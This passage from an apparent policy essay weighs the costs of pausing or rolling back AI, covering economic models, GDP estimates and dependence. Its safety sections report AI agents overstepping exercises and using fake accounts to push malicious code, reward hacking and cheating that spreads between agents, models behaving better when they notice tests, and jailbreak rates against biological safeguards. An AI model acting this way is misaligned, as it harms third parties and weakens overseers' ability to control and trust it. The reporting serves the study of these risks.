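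Narayanan and Kapoor think AI adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organizations and regulations change slowly. A hospital might use AI for letters long before regulators let it prescribe drugs, so doctors, insurers and lawmakers would have time to find problems and adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they think drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

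*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects at first don't show that the effects will stay gradual. But it doesn't support a pause either, citing the risk that America's adversaries would continue. Narayanan (2026) accepts a similar limit to his argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he writes that the framework holds unless there is a sudden break with the past, for example if AI begins to improve itself repeatedly. This exception matters because OpenAI's leaders expect AI that does AI research to set the pace of progress within a few years. Narayanan replies that even then, no breakthrough in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

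If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a training pause should do fairly little economic harm. Hospitals that need decades to make full use of existing models would lose little if developers stopped building better ones for two years. Their view therefore fits poorly with the comparison to electricity. Opponents of a pause can't argue at full strength both that it would do great economic harm and that institutions will have time to adapt. The harm would be great if AI were about to cause explosive growth, but institutions would then have little time. Adoption over decades would give them that time, but it would also make a pause much less harmful.

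### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Economists have tried to calculate how much danger AI's benefits would justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

*δ × v < g*

Here *δ* is the chance that the AI causes extinction that year, *g* is the economic growth it brings, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a person's annual consumption. For the average American, *v* is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption is around $40,000.

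Suppose the AI brings growth of 10 percent a year. If the annual risk of extinction is 2 percent, the left side is 12 percent, so society should never switch the AI on. If the risk is 1 percent, the left side is 6 percent, so society should go ahead. But as people get richer, they need extra money less and value their lives more, so *v* rises, and society should stop when it reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility and represent by the number *γ* (gamma). When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and society should run the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total extinction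 risk of 4 percent.

The difference is so large because well-being has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1. When *γ* is 2, on a scale where an average American's well-being today is 6, even infinite wealth would raise it only to 7, and few people would risk losing what they have now for that gain.

Jones also considers a single decision about whether to adopt AI permanently, in a world that would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year. The table shows the highest extinction risk that would be worth taking.

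| Curvature of utility | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The value view is much stronger when it relies on medical progress, as Amodei's version does, than when it relies on economic growth. Longer lives don't run into the ceiling, because a person who lives to 200 gets twice as many years of well-being as one who lives to 100.

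Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In one case with infinite wealth and a *γ* of 2, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7 percent to 3 percent if AI doesn't improve health. If AI halves the death rate, the added weight raises it from 30 percent to 91 percent, because many future generations would enjoy the longer lives.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) indicates that most estimates of people's attitudes to risk put *γ* above 1, which favors caution. But it warns that the decision may fall to a few individuals who are unusually willing to take risks. Jones adds that people in poor countries might accept more danger than rich people would, since extra money would improve their lives more.

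Jones says he made up the annual risks of 1 and 2 percent, so his model shows what the answer depends on rather than what society should do. The model also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and many people would consider the risk of extinction worse.

Contrary to the value view, the model implies that the richer AI has already made people, the stronger their reason to stop, because they have more to lose and less to gain from further growth. But this holds only because the model lets people keep their new wealth after they switch the AI off, much as they would in a training pause. The model doesn't cover a rollback, in which people would lose some of that wealth.

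Jones also leaves out the possibility of using a delay to make AI safer. An online extension of his model, also titled *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds a six-month pause that cuts the annual risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause was worthwhile only when extra wealth kept much of its value (a low *γ*), and then only if the planner cared a lot about the future or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. Caution usually goes with a high *γ*, but cautious people benefit less from the pause, probably because they would run the AI only briefly anyway. Across the cases examined, the pause changed the value of the future by between roughly −0.4 and +3.3 percent.

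### Adopting a technology that may be hard to give up

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) allows for the possibility that society can't switch AI off. In their model, each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. In their main example, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of turning out to be very harmful. If it does, the harm takes 20 years to appear on average, and half the industries using the technology by then can't go back. The damage grows in proportion to the technology's abilities. People learn about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

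An industry should adopt the new technology once the extra output this year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. Under these assumptions, the chance that harm appears in the first year and traps a given industry is only 0.5 percent, but the loss could continue forever. According to the model's formula, an industry in which the damage would be three times the output would lose about 193 times its initial annual output if it got stuck at the start and the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year. If the technology grows by 3.8 percent, the loss is 1,050 times initial annual output.

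Faster growth therefore justifies slower adoption. Under the best plan, the technology takes about 40 years to reach every industry at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. This reverses the value view, because a more promising technology justifies more caution. However, the result depends on the damage rising with productivity and exceeding the technology's output. When the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

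The model can't represent explosive growth, because it discounts the future at 4 percent a year and works only if the technology grows more slowly than that. The 3.8 percent case is close to this limit, which is why the cost of getting stuck rises so steeply. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting their results.

They also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly when other people bear some of the damage. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. The revenue lost in a halt may then overstate the loss to society, because what customers pay for AI doesn't reflect the harm to others. One remedy in the model is to keep the technology out of the industries where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen.

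### Learning about harm through use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) changes the assumption about how people learn about AI's harms. He argues that laboratory tests can miss harms that depend on how people respond to AI. For example, a school might not discover how AI affects students' motivation until many of them use it. In his model, wider use makes people more likely to notice the harm.

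To illustrate his model, suppose that AI used everywhere brings benefits of 1 a year, but has a 30 percent chance of also causing damage of 3.5 a year. If society could not learn whether AI was harmful, it would reject it, because the expected damage of 1.05 a year exceeds the benefit. Now suppose that using AI everywhere in the first year is certain to reveal any harm, while using it in half of all cases has a 50 percent chance of revealing it. If people see no harm, they use AI everywhere in the second year. The table shows the expected total over both years.

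| Use in the first year | If people can stop using AI | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Everywhere | 0.65 | −0.10 |

Wide use is the best of the three choices if people can stop, because finding out whether AI is safe is worth one bad year. If they can't stop, it is the worst choice and limited use is the best. Gans likewise finds that learning through use generally favors faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it. This reason to hurry would not apply if laboratory tests could reveal the harm.

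Gans's model suits some dangers better than others. A school that finds AI harmful can stop using it and limit the damage. But if people didn't learn that an AI system could help make a virus until someone released one, it would be too late to prevent the harm. Gans focuses on less extreme harms, such as job losses and misinformation. He also accepts that by the time harms emerge, developers may have advanced so far with one kind of AI that switching to a safer kind is difficult or impossible.

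In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. This advice is more cautious than the phrase "faster adoption" suggests.

### When halting now is better than waiting

In all three economic models, decision-makers stop when stopping is possible and worthwhile. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that companies will abandon a harmful technology whenever they can, and note that without this assumption some would keep using it after a disaster. But the entrenchment argument is that people will not reliably stop.

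An illustration shows how much this matters. Suppose a government can halt AI now or wait a year:

- Halting now costs 2 and ends the risk.
- Waiting brings benefits of 3 and reveals whether AI is dangerous, which has a 10 percent chance.
- If AI is dangerous, a late halt costs 30, and failing to halt costs 100.

Let *q* be the chance that society fails to halt after learning of the danger. If AI is dangerous, the expected loss is 30 × (1 − *q*) + 100 × *q*, which equals 30 + 70*q*. Since the chance of danger is one in ten, waiting is worth

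*3 − (3 + 7q) = −7q*

Halting now is worth −2, so it is better only if 7*q* is greater than 2, which means *q* must be above 2/7, or about 29 percent.

In this example, a late halt costs fifteen times as much as an early one, but waiting is still the better choice if society can be trusted to halt when it learns of the danger. The value view is therefore right that a rising cost isn't enough to justify halting early, but its conclusion holds only if *q* is low.

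The answer also depends on the other numbers. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change | When halting now is better |
|---|---|
| None | *q* is above 29% |
| Halting now costs 4 instead of 2 | *q* is above 57% |
| Halting now costs more than 7 | Never |
| A late halt costs 10 instead of 30 | *q* is above 44% |
| A late halt costs more than 50 | Always |
| The chance of danger is 5% | Never |
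| The chance of danger is 20% | Always |

If wolajacy is right that a pause would end investment in AI, halting now might well cost more than 7, in which case waiting would be better even if society were certain to fail to act later. If people became so dependent on AI that a late halt cost more than 50, halting now would be better even if society were certain to act later. The illustration favors an early halt in one respect, because it assumes that halting removes the danger, while a real pause might only postpone it.

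Ordinary short-sightedness wouldn't stop officials from choosing a halt in this example. If they gave future harm half the weight of present costs, they would count the loss of 100 as 50 and still choose a halt that cost 30. They would refuse only if they gave future harm less than 30 percent of its proper weight, or if something else stopped them, such as a lack of legal authority, pressure from companies or fear of a rival country.

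The chance of failure probably also rises with the cost of a late halt, since people who depend on AI have more reason to resist one. Some supporters of an early pause argue that it would make later pauses more likely by showing that pausing is possible. But governments could also lower *q* without halting now, for example by giving officials legal authority to act or by helping hospitals keep trained staff. If such measures brought *q* below 29 percent, waiting would be better in this example.

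## Whether AI's usefulness and its danger come from the same capabilities

If the abilities that make AI useful also make it dangerous, a late halt will have to include the systems people rely on most. Acemoglu and Lensman assume something like this in their model, where damage rises with productivity. If usefulness and danger can be separated, a hospital could keep its AI system while the developer removed only the capabilities that threatened other people.

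How dangerous a model is depends on its capabilities, propensities and safeguards. Capabilities are what it can do, and propensities are what it tends to do without being told to, such as cheating on a task. Safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests, limit what users can get from it. A thief who wants a model's help to rob a bank needs a capable model and a way past its safeguards. An AI agent that robbed the bank on its own would need the same capability and a propensity to do such things, which better training might remove.

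### Finding software flaws

Usefulness and danger are hardest to separate in cybersecurity. Defenders have to find a flaw in a program before they can repair it, and they often break in to show that the flaw matters. Attackers find flaws and break in the same way, but they do it to steal.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, measured this ability on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results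 show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. The results are a warning sign, but they also give companies a good reason to buy the model, because they want to find the ways into their networks before criminals do.

Safeguards only roughly separate defensive uses from criminal ones, because a request from a hospital's security staff can look exactly like one from a criminal who claims to work there. Developers can give verified defenders fuller access, but this leaves everyone else with weaker tools.

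Dependence also makes it risky to withdraw a model that is already in use. Suppose hospitals rely on a model to find and repair security flaws, and governments withdraw it because criminals use it too. The hospitals would lose it at once, but criminals who had a stolen copy, or a similar model that anyone can download, could keep using it. A pause in training would avoid this problem but would not prevent the attacks that existing models already make possible.

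### Long autonomous work and AI research

Customers pay for agents that can finish a long job without supervision, and the same ability lets an agent do a lot of harm before anyone notices. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. But the model made poor choices in an open-ended research task, and METR judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

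AISI gave the same model a hacking exercise with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. A less capable model might not have managed this, but capability alone doesn't explain it, because the model had the same abilities in the other 34 runs and stayed within the exercise.

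In AI research, the capabilities developers value are almost identical to those that make the work dangerous. A model that does research well helps its developer build more capable models sooner, perhaps before anyone knows how to make them safe. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, an unreleased model scored 62.8 percent on a measure of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

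Few people outside AI companies depend on models' ability to do AI research, so a ban on this use would mostly hurt developers, if inspectors could enforce it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers misalignment, meaning behavior or goals that the developer didn't intend. Its argument combines claims about capability, training and monitoring. For example, it says that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

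Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's best guess that the risk from misalignment was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

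If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much, each improvement that customers welcome also weakens the case for its safety. This supports the entrenchment argument more directly than any single incident does. Still, the review was brief, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and found weak evidence of safety rather than evidence of misalignment. With better evidence about training and monitoring, a more capable model could be judged just as safe.

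### How often agents cheat

Bad behavior did not simply rise with capability in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and measured how often each model cheated. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table shows results from the tracker and from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

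| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that completed every test on Zero Energy, cheated least. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. The estimates are imprecise (the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent), but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Developers can evidently build very capable models that seldom cheat on ordinary tasks.

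Newer models don't always behave better, however. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than two of OpenAI's earlier models did. Models may also behave better when they notice they are being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because they noticed the tests or because their training had improved.

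AI agents may cheat more on harder tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at one early set of programming tasks. In experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent copied it. A low cheating rate in an agent tested alone is therefore limited reassurance for a hospital whose agents work with those of its insurer and suppliers.

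Customers lose little when developers reduce cheating, and they have good reason to pay for it, because they don't want an agent that deletes a colleague's files. But they have to notice the cheating first. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking tasks and found an average pass rate of 41.5 percent, which fell to 26.1 percent after excluding passes obtained by cheating. A buyer who looked only at pass rates could reward the models that cheated most. Public tests like Gray Swan's can correct this, though the company also sells private tests to the developers it rates.

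### Dangerous knowledge of biology

Knowledge that helps a scientist design a vaccine can also help someone make a virus more dangerous, so an AI model's usefulness to virologists is closely linked to its danger. But most customers never need this knowledge. For example, a model can check a hospital's prescriptions without being able to explain how to make a virus spread more easily.

Developers can block dangerous questions after training. Amodei says Anthropic uses very strong biological safeguards because trials of how much its models help people with biological work gave worrying results, and because it has blocked possible attempts to make weapons. In a reply reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he lists these safeguards among steps that were commercially very costly to the company. The safeguards seem to lose Anthropic business, probably because they also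 turn away legitimate biologists.

Safeguards of this kind can also be bypassed. Gray Swan puts the chance that one attempt gets past the biological safeguards at 2.9 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards at least once in about 24 attempts. One success wouldn't necessarily yield a usable weapon, and a developer might close the attacker's account first.

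Another method is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics but did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted acquiring the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the training computation.

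These models were far smaller than frontier models, and they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. A much more capable model might also work out some of what the filter had removed. Filtering makes a model less useful mainly to biologists, and a developer could sell them a separate, unfiltered model under closer supervision. Other customers have little reason to pay for filtering or to object to it. Filtering is especially valuable for models with downloadable weights, because users can remove safeguards that a developer adds later.

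Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't fix the model that the hospital already uses. But if the developer had a filtered model of similar quality ready, the hospital could switch to it without bringing back its clerks.

### AI that answers questions but doesn't act

Bengio and colleagues propose a more radical separation in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They want to build a "Scientist AI" that explains observations, answers questions, and estimates its own uncertainty, but has no goals and takes no actions in the world. It could help people do research, or check an AI agent's planned actions and block those too likely to cause harm.

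This design addresses the danger of AI acting against people's wishes. It does much less to prevent misuse, since a person could ask it how to make a virus and then act on the answer. Someone could also turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that carried out each answer and prompted it for the next step. Bengio's proposal would therefore still need safeguards and limits on access.

An AI that only answers questions would also lack much of what customers now pay for. A hospital could ask it which beds to free, but staff would have to make the arrangements. That would be slower and more expensive, though it would preserve the staff and skills needed for a later rollback. In 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to pursue this research with donations, which suggests that he didn't expect the market to fund it. Companies might be more willing to buy the version that checks agents,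 because they could keep the agents too.

### Which dangers a halt could isolate

| Danger | What it depends on most | What people would lose if developers removed its source |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals using AI to break into computers | Capability | The ability to find and repair flaws with AI |
| AI research moving too fast for people to check | Capability | Faster AI progress, but few services already in use |
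| Help with making a virus | Specialized knowledge, and the safeguards around it | Help for some biologists, and little for anyone else |
| Agents cheating or exceeding their instructions | Training, and the setting in which agents work | Very little, and customers might gain more reliable agents |
| A capable model secretly working against people | Both training and capability, with limited capability providing most of the reassurance so far | Much of the value of autonomous agents, if no one could verify that training had worked |

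Greater capability can also worsen the dangers that training reduces, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If training cut cheating from 8 percent of runs to 0.8 percent, but greater capability made the average instance of cheating 20 times as harmful, the expected harm per run would double.

The entrenchment argument is therefore strongest for cybersecurity, where defenders would depend on the same ability that a rollback would remove. It is weakest for dangerous biology, provided that developers separate out the dangerous knowledge before organizations come to rely on a model that has it. For autonomous agents, the argument's strength depends on whether researchers can learn to verify good behavior before customers hand over work that they can't easily take back.

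## What a halt would cost today

The American economy depends on AI in two ways. Chipmakers, builders and shareholders depend on AI investment, the money companies spend on data centers because they expect better models and more customers. Organizations such as hospitals depend on using AI. A training pause would mainly reduce investment, while a rollback would reduce use as well. The largest figures in the debate measure investment, so they are a poor guide to how much people would miss AI itself.

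### Why the headline estimates are too high

In May 2026 the investor David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser until March, wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He credited AI with 75 percent of economic growth in the first quarter. *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) shows how to arrive at such a figure. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2 percent, and investment in information-processing equipment, software and research contributed 1.52 percentage points of that.

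Other economists have made similar estimates. According to Fortune (2025), Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that without investment in data centers and information technology, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, credits AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

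But Furman later found a much smaller effect using the Federal Reserve's full model of the economy, which has 284 equations. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he estimated what would have happened if spending on data centers and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. He found that the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

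Imports explain most of the gap. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports when they calculate it. If a company in Virginia buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, American investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and GDP stays the same. Furman assumes about 90 percent of the computers and 80 percent of the communications equipment come from abroad, along with 10 percent of what goes into construction. By the third quarter, spending above the old trend had reached 1.3 percent of GDP. Imports accounted for about 1 percentage point of that, leaving roughly 0.3.

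*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve, makes a similar correction. The table shows its estimates in percentage points of annual growth, based on the figures in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

| Quarter | AI-related spending | Net imports of computers and parts | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
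| First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

Even in the stronger quarter, AI investment accounted for about a third of growth, less than half the share that Sacks gave. Soto and colleagues warn that such estimates depend heavily on which spending counts as AI. Software and ordinary office computers, for example, would still sell without an AI boom.

The headline figures also describe growth, while Furman's describes the size of the economy. Statisticians report quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted all year. A contribution of 1.52 points at an annual rate makes the economy a little under 0.4 percent larger that quarter, so three-quarters of growth can be a small fraction of GDP.

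Finally, simple subtraction assumes that nothing would have replaced the data centers. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, objects that in a market economy the people and materials now devoted to AI would not otherwise sit idle. There is some evidence that the boom has displaced other work. Investment in housing fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 while investment in computers rose by 37.4 percent, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes the fall in housing to data centers. Furman adds that spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell by 13 percent in a year.

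Some of that work would return if companies stopped building data centers, but not immediately. An electrician can move to another site within weeks, but a developer may need a year or more to plan a new factory. Furman also cautions that his result, which measures the boost from building data centers, comes from one model and leaves out any productivity gains from using AI.

### What a fall in share prices would cost

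In Furman's simulation, rising share prices did about as much for GDP as the construction itself. People who own shares tend to spend more as the shares gain value, which economists call the wealth effect. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, uses an estimate that Americans spend an extra 2.7 cents for each extra dollar of share wealth. If shares lost $3 trillion in value, consumer spending would fall by

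*$3,000 billion × 0.027 = $81 billion*

That is about 0.35 percent of consumer spending. Since consumption grew by 2.5 percent in the year to the third quarter, a loss of this size would slow its growth without reversing it. Chinn also expects GDP would keep growing, but he warns that a disorderly fall in the markets could make people and companies nervous enough to cut spending further.

Forecasters have estimated what would happen if the AI boom ended.

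| Forecaster | What happens | Effect on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | The buildout ends and the AI share gains disappear | Growth falls by about 0.5 points in the first year and 0.25 in the second |
| Capital Economics, a consultancy | Companies pull back from AI investment | Growth falls by about 0.3 points, probably without a recession |
| TS Lombard, a research firm | AI investment slumps and technology shares fall by 40 percent | GDP falls by about 2 points, with a mild recession and 800,000 jobs lost in data center construction |

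The TS Lombard forecast summarized in 董's *AI崩盘终极推演* is so much worse partly because it assumes that about $20 trillion of share value disappears. If consumers spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar lost, their spending would fall by $540 billion, or about 1.6 percent of GDP. Even so, the firm doesn't expect a financial crisis like the one in 2008, because households and companies outside the industry are in good financial health and the Federal Reserve has room to cut interest rates.

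These forecasts all assume that investors lose confidence or run short of money, not that a government orders a halt. Capital Economics' mild forecast, reported in EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026), depends on continued demand for AI services, which would give developers a reason to finish data centers already under construction. A training pause would preserve much of that demand, but the mild forecasts don't apply to a rollback, which would destroy it.

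According to the same analysis, more of the damage would fall on Taiwan and South Korea, which supply the equipment. A halt would cost the United States less because it imports this equipment, but those sales are export income for Taiwan and South Korea. A country could therefore have good economic reasons to oppose a pause even if its own hospitals and firms hardly used AI.

### How markets reacted to the call for a slowdown

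Chip stocks fell on September 14, 2026, the first trading day after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, closed down 3.36 percent and lost $176.6 billion in value, according to 郑 (2026), in *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*. ASML, which makes the machines that chip factories use, fell 7.25 percent. But the Nasdaq index, dominated by technology companies, fell only 0.56 percent.

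Nvidia's loss was large in dollars but not unusual for the company, which had gained $441.5 billion in a single day less than three weeks earlier after forecasting strong sales. By the same rule of 2.7 cents per dollar, the September loss would reduce consumer spending by less than $5 billion.

Shares in some of the companies that buy the chips rose that morning. Alphabet gained almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*. The analyst Gil Luria told her that if AI progress slowed, these companies could stop building data centers and collect the income from those they already had. Similarly, Amazon's cash flow surged after the pandemic when it cut back on building warehouses. Investors in AI therefore don't all have the same interest in preventing a pause.

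The price changes are weak evidence of how markets would react to an actual pause. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week, both of which would have depressed shares anyway. Luria also doubted that the companies would slow down, since none had announced a moratorium on training. If most investors agreed with him, share prices reflected only a small chance of a pause, and an enforceable ban would have moved them much more.

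### Money that companies have already promised

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported. The total covers data centers, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. It is not an estimate of what a halt would cost, partly because companies would still use many of the buildings and much of the electricity to run existing models, and could sell or cancel some of the rest.

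AI investment can become harder to reverse as it grows. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that American data center projects will require $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032. That would be about 3.6 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent building its railroads or highways. Five companies' capital spending should exceed $800 billion in 2026, surpassing the cash from their operations for the first time. They are filling the gap with debt, leases and joint ventures, so a growing share of the losses from a halt would fall on lenders and outside investors.

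The data center Meta is building in Louisiana shows how hard these obligations can be to see. In 董's account of the TS Lombard report, Meta sold 80 percent of the $30 billion project to an investor, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion. Meta backed the debt by promising to rent the site for 20 years. But because the lease is split into five four-year terms, only a small part of the obligation appears on Meta's balance sheet. TS Lombard estimates that such hidden liabilities total $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion across the industry.

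Economists disagree about how dangerous it is for AI companies and their suppliers to finance one another. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026), Darrell Duffie of Stanford argues that this makes the industry more fragile. Jonathan Parker of MIT disagrees, arguing that when chipmakers lend to their customers, they keep the risk inside the industry and away from banks and pension funds. Parker's argument is less reassuring now that so much of the money comes from outside lenders.

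Like Krugman, Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall even without a halt. It forecasts slower growth in 2027 and a decline in 2028, with share prices falling as well (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). Macroeconomists in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession, though their most common forecast was that it would begin in 2029 or later. A pause just before a fall in investment would bring forward losses that investors were going to suffer anyway, while a pause afterward would interrupt less investment.

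### How widely firms and workers use AI

Surveys show that many organizations use AI, but most use it lightly. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms use it.

More workers use AI than these figures might suggest, partly because large firms adopt it more often and employ more people. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 percent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 45 percent a year earlier, and 16 percent said they used it every day, up from 10 percent. Daily use is growing proportionally faster than occasional use, and daily users are the most likely to struggle without AI.

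Few companies have seen much financial benefit from AI so far. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, about the same share as the year before. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's effects on productivity and the labor market still appear small, and that most firms use it little or not at all.

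These surveys measure adoption, which is different from dependence. The Census Bureau asks whether a business has used AI in the past two weeks. A bakery whose owner used a chatbot to write one advertisement would count, and so would a software company whose products fail without AI. To measure dependence, a survey would have to ask how much work would stop if AI disappeared, how long staff would need to take it over, and whether anyone still knew how to do it. Adoption figures can also miss dependence, since a clinic might say it uses no AI while relying on a billing company that does.

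Low profits from using AI are weak evidence that firms could easily give it up. A firm that replaced its clerks with AI might save nothing because the AI costs as much as the clerks did, but it would still have no clerks if the AI were withdrawn.

### What happened when people lost access

What happens when people suddenly lose access to an AI system is better evidence of dependence than surveys are. On March 31, 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected to how it handled personal information. Access returned four weeks later. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used records from the code-hosting site GitHub to compare the output of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. Italian developers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days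 after the ban and then recovered. Interest in tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose at the same time.

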